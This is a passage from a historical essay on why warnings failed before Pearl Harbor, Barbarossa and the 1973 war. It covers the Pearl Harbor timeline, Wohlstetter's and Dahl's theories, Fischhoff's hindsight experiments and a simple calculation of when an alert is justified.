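The table gives the local time in both places. The times for Marshall's telegram come from American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor: Who Blundered?*, an article written about twenty years after the attack. Accounts of the events in Hawaii differ by a few minutes.

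| Washington | Hawaii | Event | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 p.m., 6 December | 4:00 p.m., 6 December | Roosevelt receives thirteen parts of the Japanese note | 15 h 55 min |
| 8:00 a.m., 7 December | 2:30 a.m., 7 December | Codebreakers have the fourteenth part ready | 5 h 25 min |
| 9:28 a.m. | 3:58 a.m. | A minesweeper's crew tells the Ward about a submarine | 3 h 57 min |
| 11:15 a.m. | 5:45 a.m. | Marshall reaches his office | 2 h 10 min |
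| 12:01 p.m. | 6:31 a.m. | The Army's message center accepts Marshall's telegram | 84 min |
| 12:10 p.m. | 6:40 a.m. | The Ward attacks a submarine | 75 min |
| 12:23 p.m. | 6:53 a.m. | The Ward's captain sends his second report | 62 min |
| 12:32 p.m. | 7:02 a.m. | Radar operators at Opana detect aircraft | 53 min |
| 12:42 p.m. | 7:12 a.m. | The Ward's report reaches the naval base watch officer | 43 min |
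| 12:50 p.m. | 7:20 a.m. | The duty officer dismisses the radar report | 35 min |
| 1:00 p.m. | 7:30 a.m. | Tokyo's chosen hour for delivering its note | 25 min |
| 1:03 p.m. | 7:33 a.m. | Marshall's telegram reaches Honolulu | 22 min |
| 1:05 p.m. | 7:35 a.m. | Kimmel hears about the submarine | 20 min |
| 1:25 p.m. | 7:55 a.m. | The first bombs fall | 0 |

### The first thirteen parts

On 6 December Tokyo began sending its Washington embassy a fourteen-part reply to the American statement of 26 November. By that evening American codebreakers had read thirteen of the parts. In the reply, the Japanese government gave its own account of the talks and rejected the American statement as a basis for negotiation.

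Navy lieutenant Lester Schulz carried the thirteen parts to the White House in a locked pouch. Time's *Pearl Harbor Fireside Scene* reports the account he gave the joint congressional committee four years later. Roosevelt read the papers for ten minutes, waited while his adviser Harry Hopkins read them, and said, "This means war." Hopkins thought it a pity that the United States could not strike first. Roosevelt agreed, but said that a peaceful democracy could not do that. They discussed where Japan would attack, and Hopkins guessed Indochina. Neither man mentioned Pearl Harbor or when the war might begin.

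Schulz's account is only modest evidence against the claim that Roosevelt knew the target, because Schulz soon left the room and a president with such a secret would have been unlikely to discuss it in front of a lieutenant.

Roosevelt tried to reach Admiral Stark, who was at the theater, but decided not to have him called out for fear of alarming the public. When Stark got home, he learned that he was to telephone the White House, but nobody recorded what the two men said. General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, saw no need to disturb Marshall or Stimson at home.

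Nearly sixteen hours remained before the attack. A new warning based on the thirteen parts of the Japanese message would mostly have repeated the old one, since they gave no time or place and Washington already expected the talks to fail. It would have been more useful to telephone Short that night and ask how he was preparing, which would have revealed that he was guarding only against sabotage.

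That evening Lieutenant Colonel George Bicknell, an Army intelligence officer, hurried to Short's house with the transcript of a telephone call that the FBI in Honolulu had recorded. In the call, a man named Mori told someone in Tokyo about aircraft flights, searchlights and the number of ships in Pearl Harbor. He also talked oddly about flowers, which Bicknell thought were a code. Short, who was about to leave for a dinner dance with his wife, told Bicknell that he was perhaps "too intelligence-conscious" and that they could discuss it in the morning. The Navy's district intelligence officer put his copy of the transcript aside until Monday, for a Japanese linguist to study.

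The mention of flowers may have meant nothing, but the questions about ships and searchlights were plainly about military matters. Short had also heard that the Japanese consulate was burning its papers. He had about twelve hours before the attack, enough time to put ammunition beside the guns and spread out the aircraft.

### The order to deliver the note at one o'clock

The fourteenth part of Japan's message was ready by 8 a.m. on Sunday. Its tone was milder than American intelligence officers had expected. In it, the Japanese government regretted that further negotiation could not produce an agreement, but did not declare war.

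Two shorter messages worried Colonel Bratton of Army intelligence much more. In one, Tokyo told the embassy to destroy its last cipher machine at once. In the other, it told the ambassador to deliver the reply at 1 p.m. that day, if possible to the secretary of state. It was unusual to set an exact hour for delivering a diplomatic note, especially on a Sunday.

Bratton tried to reach Marshall, who was out riding near his quarters. According to American Heritage, a car or motorcycle could have reached him within fifteen minutes, but Marshall disliked interruptions off duty. He got home at 10:30, learned that an important message was waiting, and got to his office about 45 minutes later.

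One o'clock in Washington was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii and 2 a.m. the next day in Manila. An officer who compared the times might have noticed that the hour suited an air raid on Hawaii, because carrier pilots attacking at dawn would arrive at about that time. But the hour also fitted the landings in South-East Asia that Washington expected, because troops often land in darkness, so the order came close to giving the time of the attack but did not show where it would happen.

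Marshall understood its importance as soon as he read it. "Something is going to happen at one o'clock," he told his officers. He telephoned Stark, who at first thought the commanders had already been warned enough. Marshall took about three minutes to draft a telegram for the Army commanders in the Philippines, Hawaii, Panama and the western United States. Stark then called back and asked him to have them inform the Navy.

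### Marshall's telegram

Bratton took the draft to the Army's message center. Marshall sent him back to find out how long it would take, and the answer was thirty minutes. Marshall then sent him again to find out whether that included decoding at the other end, and Bratton reported that it did. It was now noon in Washington and 6:30 in Hawaii, so the telegram should have reached Short almost an hour before the attack.

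The message center had been out of radio contact with Hawaii since 10:20, so Colonel French, the officer in charge, sent the telegram by Western Union to San Francisco and from there by RCA's commercial radio to Honolulu. He had used this route before and saw no reason to tell Marshall. RCA's Honolulu office received the telegram at 7:33, but it was too early to use the teletype to Army headquarters at Fort Shafter, so RCA gave it to a motorcycle messenger.

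The messenger was caught in the attack and reached Fort Shafter at 11:45 a.m., after getting through traffic jams and roadblocks. Short received the decoded text at 2:58 p.m., seven hours after the first bombs fell. (American Heritage gives the Washington time as 9:58 p.m., but the time difference makes it 8:28.) Short sent a copy to Kimmel, who threw it in the wastebasket.

Marshall could have telephoned Short using the scrambler on his desk, which made conversations unintelligible to eavesdroppers. A call at noon would have given Short 85 minutes' warning. Marshall apparently feared that the Japanese could unscramble the call and would then either learn that the Americans were reading their codes or attack sooner. His fear of exposing the codebreaking was reasonable, but his fear of an earlier attack made less sense once he believed that something would happen within the hour. He was also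 thinking mainly of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Army in the Philippines, so he might well have called Manila first.

The telegram's wording was another problem. Marshall wrote that Japan was presenting what amounted to an ultimatum at one o'clock and had ordered its embassy to destroy its code machine. He said he did not know what the hour meant and told Short to "be on alert accordingly." Short believed that he was already on alert and that Washington had approved, so even if he had read the telegram at seven, he might have just doubled the guard against saboteurs. A telephone call would have been better mainly because either man could have asked the other what he meant.

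### The Ward and the submarine

Before the air attack, the Japanese sent five two-man submarines toward Pearl Harbor. At 3:58 a.m. the crew of the minesweeper Condor signalled by flashing light to the destroyer Ward that they had seen what looked like a submarine. William Outerbridge, the Ward's captain, recounted in U.S. Congress' *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941* that he understood the submarine was heading west and searched for about an hour without finding it. When he asked again, the Condor's crew told him it had been heading for the harbor entrance, so he had been looking in the wrong direction.

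Neither ship reported the sighting to shore. Outerbridge reasoned that the Condor's captain could not have been sure of it, since he had not reported it. The captain may have thought that telling the Ward was enough. At 4:58 the Navy opened the net across the harbor entrance to let two minesweepers in and left it open until 8:40, according to the Roberts Commission's findings in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. A report at 3:58 would have given the base nearly four hours' warning, almost exactly the notice Short's aircraft needed to fly. But one uncertain periscope sighting would probably not have persuaded the Army to wake its pilots.

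The second sighting was much clearer. The Ward's helmsman noticed a small conning tower moving behind the Antares, a supply ship towing a barge toward the harbor. Outerbridge had never seen a submarine like it, and he had orders to attack any unescorted submarine in that area. At about 6:40 his gunners hit the base of the conning tower, and his crew dropped depth charges as the submarine went under.

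Outerbridge's first radio report mentioned only the depth charges. Worried that officers ashore would think he had bombed a whale, he sent a second report saying that he had also "fired upon" the submarine. This meant that he had seen it on the surface, because a deck gun is fired at a visible target. He timed the second report at 6:53 from the radio log. The ship's own account, Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack*, gives 6:45.

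The report did not reach the watch officer at the naval base until 7:12. He ordered the destroyer Monaghan out to help and began telephoning his superiors. Busy lines and repeated requests for the Ward to confirm its report slowed him down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*. Kimmel heard at 7:35, or about 7:40 in American Heritage's account, and set off for his headquarters.

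The officers ashore had some reason for doubt because they had received many false submarine reports. Even after the attack, Outerbridge counted eighteen sonar contacts in ten days without seeing another submarine. According to Navy Secretary Knox's report, which Congress later printed, Admiral Bloch wondered whether the Ward's attack might be the start of the war but dismissed the idea because of the earlier contacts. He gave too little weight to the gunfire, which set this report apart from those based on sonar.

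Bloch and Kimmel's staff could have ordered the ships to man their guns and close their watertight doors while someone called the Ward to check the report. If the report had proved false, the sailors would have lost part of a Sunday morning. An hour was enough time for these preparations, but not for most of the battleships to raise steam and leave. Crews whose ships sank in deep water might also have fared worse than those in the shallow harbor.

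The Navy could also have told Short about the submarine, and Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* lists the failure to do so among the Navy's faults. But a submarine was not a clear sign of an air raid. Outerbridge had sunk an enemy submarine little more than an hour before bombs began to fall on the harbor, yet when they fell he told his executive officer that workmen must be blasting a new road.

### The radar station at Opana

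Short's radar crews were due to stop work at seven. At Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott left their set on because the truck taking them to breakfast was late and Elliott needed practice. At 7:02 Lockard saw an echo so large that he thought the equipment was faulty. He checked it, found nothing wrong, and concluded that a large group of aircraft was 136 miles away and approaching. It was the first wave of the attack, 183 planes by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's count.

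Elliott later testified that he suggested calling the information center at Fort Shafter, where soldiers plotted radar reports on a map. The plotters had just left. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, Lockard recalled that the switchboard operator first said nobody was there, then left his post, against regulations, and found an officer. The officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a pilot on his second day of training at the center. Lockard insisted on speaking to him and said the group looked unusually large.

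Accounts usually give Tyler's reply as "Don't worry about it" or "Forget it", but Lockard could remember only something like "O.K." Lockard was a private talking to an officer, and he said that he and Elliott had argued only as far as they thought was "reasonably safe".

The time of the call is uncertain. Lockard remembered it as a few minutes after seven, with the planes 132 miles away. Tyler put it at about 7:15, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, and others say 7:20. The radar track helps a little. The operators lost the planes at 7:40, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, and Lockard said they were then 20 to 22 miles away. They had therefore covered about 115 miles in 38 minutes, or three miles a minute. At that speed, they would have been 132 miles away at about 7:03 and only about 80 miles away at 7:20. Lockard may have been remembering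 the first attempt to call, when there was nobody to talk to, and the later times may refer to his conversation with Tyler. If so, finding an officer took a quarter of an hour.

Tyler had good reason to think the planes were American. Twelve B-17 bombers were due from California that morning, and they arrived during the attack. Monmouth Timeline, a local history site, adds that he also considered bombers from nearby Hickam Field and Navy patrol planes. Nobody had trained him to interpret radar, and the equipment could not distinguish American planes from enemy ones. But Lockard had told him about the size of the group, and twelve bombers should not have produced the largest echo an experienced operator had ever seen. Tyler could have telephoned a senior officer for a decision.

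At 7:12 the naval watch officer learned that a destroyer had fired on a submarine at the harbor entrance. At 7:20 Tyler still did not know this, and the watch officer did not know about the radar echo. Each report had an innocent explanation, but two false alarms within half an hour, ten days after a war warning, would have been an unlikely coincidence. The center was meant to combine such information, but the Army was still using its radar only for training.

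A general alarm at 7:20 would have given 35 minutes' warning. Sailors could have manned the ships' guns, and ground crews could have started spreading out the Army's parked planes. But because of Short's sabotage alert, most of the Army's fighters could not have taken off in time, and its anti-aircraft gunners would still have been fetching ammunition when the attack began. The radar report might have been most useful after that point. Elliott's plot showed that the planes came from the north, so the Navy could have used it to decide where to look for the carriers.

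### The aircraft lost in the Philippines

MacArthur had far more time. Marshall's telegram went to Manila without delay, and news of the attack on Hawaii followed before dawn on 8 December, local time. Yet when Japanese bombers reached Clark Field, the main American bomber base, shortly after noon, about nine hours after that news, they found aircraft lined up on the ground. They destroyed about half of the B-17s in the Philippines and dozens of fighters at Clark and a smaller field nearby.

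The three senior men gave conflicting explanations. Major General Lewis Brereton, who commanded MacArthur's air force, said he had asked early that morning to bomb the Japanese airfields on Formosa (now Taiwan) and that MacArthur's chief of staff, Richard Sutherland, told him to wait. Sutherland blamed Brereton, saying he had no proper reconnaissance of the targets and had failed to move all the B-17s south to Mindanao, out of Japanese range, as ordered. MacArthur said after the war that he had never heard of Brereton's proposal and that bombers without fighter escort could not have succeeded.

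Each man was defending his reputation, and the United States, which held eight official inquiries into Pearl Harbor, never investigated the losses at Clark Field in the same way. MacArthur may have hesitated because he, like Short, had orders to let Japan strike first. Those orders would explain caution before dawn, but not after he knew about the attack on Hawaii. His point about fighter escort is fair, but it is a reason not to attack Formosa and does not explain why the bombers were still at Clark.

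Bad luck also played a part. The B-17s had taken off that morning to avoid being caught on the ground in a raid. Fog on Formosa delayed the Japanese. By the time they arrived, the bombers had landed to prepare for a mission that MacArthur's headquarters had finally approved, and fighters had landed to refuel. American radar detected the approaching planes, but accounts differ on whether the warning reached Clark Field and who received it.

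Everyone at MacArthur's headquarters knew that Japan had attacked, so disbelief cannot explain these losses. Headquarters had not decided what to do with the bombers. Sending them to Mindanao at dawn would have saved most of them, even if no one could predict when the Japanese would come. While they waited at Clark for orders, they were safe only if they happened to be in the air when the Japanese arrived, and no bomber could stay up all day.

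## Where each warning stopped, and whether disbelief explains it

The table lists fifteen of the main warnings and the step in the warning chain that did most to stop each one. Several failed at more than one step, so some of the choices of step are debatable.

| Defender | Warning | Step that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Report of Hitler's order, December 1940 | Collection | The source had not seen the order and gave the wrong month |
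| Soviet Union | Accurate invasion plan in Golikov's report, March 1941 | Analysis | Golikov dismissed reports of war that spring as disinformation |
| Soviet Union | Churchill's message, April | Belief | Stalin distrusted Churchill, who had disguised his source |
| Soviet Union | Schulenburg's hints, May | Belief | Moscow could take them for the start of blackmail |
| Soviet Union | Count of German divisions, May and June | Analysis | Inflated totals made the build-up look incomplete |
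| Soviet Union | Berlin agents' report, 17 June | Belief | Stalin called the source a disinformer |
| Soviet Union | German deserters, 21–22 June | Decision | Stalin ordered a partial alert, too late for most units |
| United States | Japanese naval messages in JN-25 | Decoding | The Navy read the revealing ones only after the war |
| United States | Tokyo's request for ship positions, September | Analysis | Officers in Washington thought it routine and did not send it to Hawaii |
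| United States | War warnings, 27 November | Decision | Short guarded against sabotage, and Kimmel ordered no long-range search |
| United States | Silence of the Japanese carriers | Analysis | Layton thought they were in home waters |
| United States | Order to deliver Japan's note at one o'clock | Delivery | Marshall's telegram reached Short after the attack |
| United States | The Ward's report of a submarine | Delivery | It took 42 minutes to reach Kimmel |
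| United States | Radar echo at Opana | Analysis | Tyler took the planes for American bombers |
| United States | News of Pearl Harbor, in the Philippines | Decision | MacArthur's headquarters left bombers within Japanese range |

### What belief would have changed

Disbelief was the main obstacle for three of the fifteen warnings, all of them Soviet. That count depends on which warnings the table includes, so a more useful test is what would have happened if the recipient had fully believed each one. If Stalin had believed the Berlin agents, he could have ordered his air force to disperse five days before the invasion. But Marshall did believe that something would happen at one o'clock, and his telegram still arrived too late. MacArthur's headquarters knew for certain that Japan had attacked, so disbelief was not the main obstacle there either. Nor could disbelief have been the obstacle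 with JN-25 messages that nobody had read.

Disbelief can also affect a warning before it reaches a leader. American officers who thought an air raid on Hawaii unlikely had less reason to see anything unusual in Tokyo's questions about ships, and Layton had less reason to look for the carriers north of Oahu. Golikov expected Hitler to deal with Britain first, and this influenced how he presented his own agents' reports. If these three failures of analysis also count as disbelief, then disbelief accounts for six of the fifteen, and the other nine had different causes.

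Stolen information therefore matters only when somebody with the authority to act takes it seriously enough to do something. The stronger claim, that it matters only when a decision-maker believes it, is wrong in two ways. Belief is often not enough, because someone must still choose a useful measure and carry it out in time. Kuznetsov's fleets went on alert quickly because he had prepared the signal beforehand. Full belief is also not always necessary, since a leader can reasonably act on a report he thinks is probably false.

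Stalin disbelieved British warnings, and they probably also strengthened his suspicion that London wanted to drag him into the war, which made the next warning harder to accept.

### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter wrote her book on Pearl Harbor while working at RAND, an American research organisation that studied nuclear strategy. According to History News Network, she wanted to use the attack to judge the likelihood of a surprise nuclear attack on the United States. Her main source was the 39 volumes of the congressional hearings of 1945 and 1946.

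She argued that no one in Washington had put the available evidence together. According to her publisher's summary, the evidence was scattered among several agencies. Some of it got lost among signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia, and bureaucracy or secrecy delayed other parts.

The theory fits the September ship-location message very well. Tokyo was asking about ships in several other ports, and the few people who saw the Honolulu request had many other messages to think about. It also fits Stark's repeated predictions that Japan would attack the Soviet Union.

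But noise does not explain why Marshall's telegram went by motorcycle or why Short's gunners had no ammunition beside them. The hearings mostly recorded what officials had read and remembered, so they were a better guide to the messages that reached them than to those the Navy had failed to decrypt. Noise also explains Moscow's failure less well than Whaley's idea of a single attractive wrong answer.

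In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant a routine obsession with dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely. This describes Short's concern with sabotage quite well. It is harder to apply to the air raid because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on Pearl Harbor had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. On 14 August 1941, a Honolulu newspaper printed the headline "General Short Sees Danger of Oahu Air Raid". Short had clearly imagined a raid, but in November he did not think one was likely enough to prepare for.

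The political scientist Amy Zegart, in a video for the Hoover Institution, accepts the idea of signals and noise but thinks the most important problem was that no organisation brought the intelligence together. She describes the creation of the Central Intelligence Agency after the war as a response to this. A central office could certainly have compared the ship-location message with Popov's questionnaire. But bringing intelligence together does not guarantee that it will be interpreted correctly. Stalin already received reports from the Soviet spy services, diplomats and border troops, and he still reached the wrong conclusion.

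### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

Anyone who makes a table like the one above knows what happened, which makes it hard to judge what people should have seen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this problem in three experiments with Israeli students, which he describes in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 article.

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some did not learn how the event ended. The others also read a final sentence that gave one of four endings as true. For the war, these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, so most were false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts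 in the passage.

Students who had not read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. False endings had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4 percent chance, compared with 21.3 percent among those who had not read an ending.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events, and made 24 such comparisons. The reported ending seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

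Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had not read an ending rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter on this point: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." People judging the evidence from 1941 have the same difficulty as the students, because they already know which reports to look for.

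In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They rated that ending 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told it. In the third, he asked 94 students to predict how other students who had not read an ending would answer. Those of the 94 who had read one overestimated by 8.7 points how likely it would seem to the others. Neither result was significantly smaller than the original 10.8 points, so trying to ignore the ending barely helped.

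Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a well-informed Soviet analyst in June 1941 would have put the chance of an invasion that month at 40 percent. If the same effect applied, a modern reader of the same papers would put it at about 57 percent and might think the analyst careless. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because Fischhoff's students were reading about obscure events, while every modern reader has heard of Barbarossa.

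Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen there. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. The participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Many witnesses from 1941 testified or wrote memoirs after much longer gaps. Bratton could sincerely remember being more worried by the ship-location message than he was at the time.

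Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both also covered symptoms of depression, so they may come from the same study. The evidence still favours a hindsight effect, but its size seems to vary a good deal between groups of people.

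*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that extreme hindsight bias could lead to "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". People who think the attacks of 1941 were obvious will expect the next attack to be obvious too.

### The problem of studying only failures

Hindsight is one reason to be careful with lessons from 1941. Another is that most research on warning has looked at governments that an enemy surprised, which makes it hard to tell the causes of surprise from conditions that are common with or without it. Suppose researchers find that leaders had ignored warnings in twenty out of twenty surprise attacks. If leaders had also ignored some warnings in each of twenty attacks that surprised nobody, then ignoring warnings cannot explain why only some attacks came as a surprise.

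In a roundtable with colleagues, Robert Jervis admits he taught his students to avoid this mistake and then made it himself. He praises Bar-Joseph and McDermott for comparing failures with successes in the same war. Jeffrey Friedman adds that each of their comparisons begins with a failure, which may make leaders in general look worse than they are.

Successful warnings are also hard to find. If a government mobilises in time and the enemy calls off the attack, the prediction of war looks like a mistake. The political scientist Avi Shlaim made this point in an article on the 1973 war, which Richard Betts quotes in a footnote. Because Germany invaded, historians can study the warnings Stalin ignored, but they have much more trouble identifying an invasion that an alert prevented.

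### Dahl on precise warning and receptive leaders

Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) uses intelligence successes to challenge Wohlstetter's explanation. Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argues that better analysis of scattered clues rarely prevents an attack, and that defenders need precise tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen to it. He mainly compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, which the same fleet fought six months later.

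Before the Battle of Midway, the Navy had made enough progress with JN-25 to read some messages. Joseph Rochefort's team in Hawaii concluded that Japan was planning a major attack on the base at Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet, acted on the warning, and American planes sank four Japanese carriers. The National WWII Museum reports that Rochefort felt personally responsible for having missed the attack on Pearl Harbor.

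Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025) attributes the difference between Midway and Pearl Harbor to responsibility. Before Midway, intelligence officers knew exactly who should get the warning, and Nimitz knew it was his job to respond. Before Pearl Harbor, everybody seemed to think somebody else had the full picture. This fits Short and Kimmel, who each relied on searches or radar that the other was not fully providing. *Pearl Harbor and Midway*, a 2016 article by McDermott and Bar-Joseph, instead stresses personal trust, crediting an intelligence officer with convincing Nimitz that the officer's analysis was reliable.

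Dahl's two conditions help to distinguish the two disasters of 1941. Hawaii had no precise warning of an attack until the morning of 7 December. In *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*, the historian Richard Frank complains that books on Pearl Harbor usually neglect the immediate warnings of that day. Stalin received several dates close to the right one but was unwilling to listen, although the wrong dates and the planted ultimatum story gave him some excuse.

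Reviewers disagree about what Dahl's comparison shows. In his Air University Press review, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the Air Force officer Herman Reinhold says Dahl blames the Pearl Harbor surprise on both a lack of tactical intelligence and a poor reaction to the intelligence available. A second review for Air University Press says the information was available, analysed and presented in both battles. Reinhold's description fits the record better, since the Navy could not read the naval code and officers in Washington kept the best clue to the target from Hawaii.

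Midway also differed from Pearl Harbor in ways that had little to do with intelligence. The United States was already at war, so nobody needed to persuade Nimitz that Japan would attack, and he did not have to worry about provoking it. Friedman makes a similar point about Israel's successes later in the 1973 war, when intelligence services had more resources and leaders gave them more attention.

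Receptivity is also hard to measure separately from whether a leader acted on a warning. If his acting on it is the only evidence that he was receptive, receptivity does not explain why he acted. Dahl raised almost the same objection to Bar-Joseph and McDermott's claim that Stalin had learned from his mistakes by October 1941. Receptivity is a more useful idea where evidence from before the warning shows the leader's attitude, as with Stalin's treatment of Proskurov.

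Reinhold finds the chapters on Pearl Harbor and Midway convincing but the nine additional military cases too brief and too focused on the United States. He notes that Dahl's account of the 1973 war covers only why the United States missed it and leaves out how Israeli leaders treated their own intelligence. He also asks what Washington could have done in 1968 if it had known that the Soviet Union was about to invade Czechoslovakia. Even a precise warning to a receptive leader has little effect if the leader has no useful way to respond.

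### Betts on why failures will continue

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation could end intelligence failures, because the evidence would remain ambiguous, leaders would remain unsure what it meant, and institutions would gradually let their reforms lapse. He thought the major failures came mainly from leaders' psychology and much less from analysts missing the relevant facts.

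He was also sceptical of the usual remedies, such as always planning for the worst or appointing a devil's advocate. Some take more time than leaders have, and others solve one problem but create another. For example, if an officer's job is to predict war every week, people may soon stop listening to him.

Two cases in Betts's footnotes show why it is so hard to find a general rule for preventing intelligence failures. During the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A year earlier, they had disregarded signs of an attack on Israel because they relied on finished assessments that war was unlikely. A rule favoring either kind of intelligence would have helped in one crisis and made the other worse. Stalin risked both mistakes in 1941, because he read raw reports himself and also received finished assessments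 in which Golikov told him to distrust those reports.

Shlaim's article on the 1973 war sets out proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence, including a central office for estimates and more independence for the civilian services. The United States already had counterparts to these, as Betts points out, but American intelligence also failed to predict the war.

Betts is persuasive about failures in general, but his argument does not make every failure unavoidable. Without any change in human nature, someone in the War Department could have compared Short's reply with Marshall's order, and Short could have kept ammunition beside his guns.

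Betts's emphasis on leaders also fits Barbarossa better than Pearl Harbor. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of a later book by Betts, quotes his view that failures happen more often "at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence." In the table above, four of the seven Soviet warnings stopped at belief or decision, compared with only two of the eight American ones. The rest stopped because of unread codes, slow messages or mistaken analysis.

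Friedman notes that explanations based on universal limits tend to excuse the people involved. Wohlstetter described officials who failed to foresee an attack as "honest, dedicated, and intelligent men." Bar-Joseph and McDermott put more blame on particular leaders. Wohlstetter's description fits Kimmel fairly well but fits Stalin poorly, since he had spent years killing people who might have contradicted him.

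### When an unlikely attack justifies an alert

Commanders are rarely certain, so they have to know how much evidence is enough to act on. Schelling's foreword, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists people's inability to act "until they are sure it is the occasion" among the causes of surprise. He adds that by then it is usually too late.

A simple calculation shows why waiting to be sure can be a mistake. Suppose that an attack comes on one day in 1,000. A warning system sounds an alarm on 90 percent of the days when an attack is coming, and on 5 percent of the days when it isn't. Over 1,000 days, the commander can expect about 0.9 correct alarms and 50 false ones:

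P(attack | alarm) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8 percent

The system detects nine attacks out of ten, but more than 98 percent of its alarms are false because days without an attack are so much more common. A commander who looked only at the 98 percent figure might ignore the alarms.

He also needs to compare the burden of an alert with the loss it would prevent. The burden divided by the loss gives the action threshold, the lowest probability of attack that justifies an alert. If the loss is 100 times the burden, the threshold is 1 percent, so an alarm that is right 1.8 percent of the time is good enough to act on.

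The next table compares three policies over the 1,000 days, counting one alert as one unit of cost.

| Policy | Cost of alerts | Expected preventable loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never go on alert | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Go on alert after each alarm | 51 | 10 | 61 |
| Stay on alert every day | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Responding to every alarm minimizes the commander's expected losses, even though about fifty alarms will be false for each real one. If he waited until an attack seemed more likely than not, he would never respond.

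The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If that rate rose from 5 to about 9 percent, an alarm would no longer justify an alert. Crews also tire of false alarms and respond more slowly to the next alarm, which makes each alert less valuable than the calculation assumes.

If two systems with these error rates both sound an alarm on the same day, the probability of attack rises to about 24 percent, provided that their errors are independent. Stalin had reason to doubt that his sources' errors were independent. On the morning of 7 December, Hawaii had two reports from different services, the Ward's report of a submarine and the radar echo at Opana, but no officer connected them in time.

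An analyst also has to decide when to warn, because waiting may bring better evidence but leaves less time to use it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice mathematically and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. It finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was valuable evidence that American officers misread, and compares it to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. It also concludes that this kind of calculation was useful even though each possible attack was fairly unlikely, because the consequences were so serious. The second conclusion is easier to accept, since people who know where the carriers were may give their silence too much weight.

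A high rate of correct predictions is a poor measure of a warning service. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he told them they were mistaken. He said he was "only wrong twice," but those mistakes were about the two world wars.

### Stalin's fear that an alert would cause a war

The calculation above treats an unnecessary alert as the only harm from a false alarm. Stalin feared that an alert could bring on the war he was trying to avoid, which would make a false alarm far more harmful.

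Suppose that a war would cause a loss of 1,000 units if it caught the defender unprepared and 900 if he was on alert. The preventable loss is still 100, and the loss from an alert itself is still one unit. If an alert also has a 1 percent chance of provoking an enemy who had not planned to attack, the action threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. After an alarm with a 1.8 percent chance of being right, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking a war would make the alert a bad choice.

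Stalin's fear was therefore not foolish in itself, but by June 1941 he had much more evidence than one unreliable alarm.

Fear of provocation also makes the comparison with Hawaii uneven. Washington wanted Japan to fire the first shot, but moving ammunition to anti-aircraft guns on Oahu was very unlikely to start a war. Short should have needed far less evidence to do that than Stalin needed to move divisions on the frontier.

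### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli leaders had assumed they would get several days' warning of an Egyptian attack, but they learned of it only ten hours beforehand.

Bar-Joseph and McDermott place most of the blame on Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence. Zeira encouraged Prime Minister Golda Meir to trust a "special means of collection" inside Egypt, whose exact nature Israel still keeps secret, but he never switched it on. Meir and her advisers could therefore take comfort when it produced no warning. This false reassurance misled them more than disbelief of a clear warning did.

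An earlier false alarm also led colleagues of David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, to give his opinion less weight in October 1973, when he was right. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than they did in October. When no attack came in May, Elazar lost credibility, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. Betts got this account from the political scientist Michael Handel in 1977.

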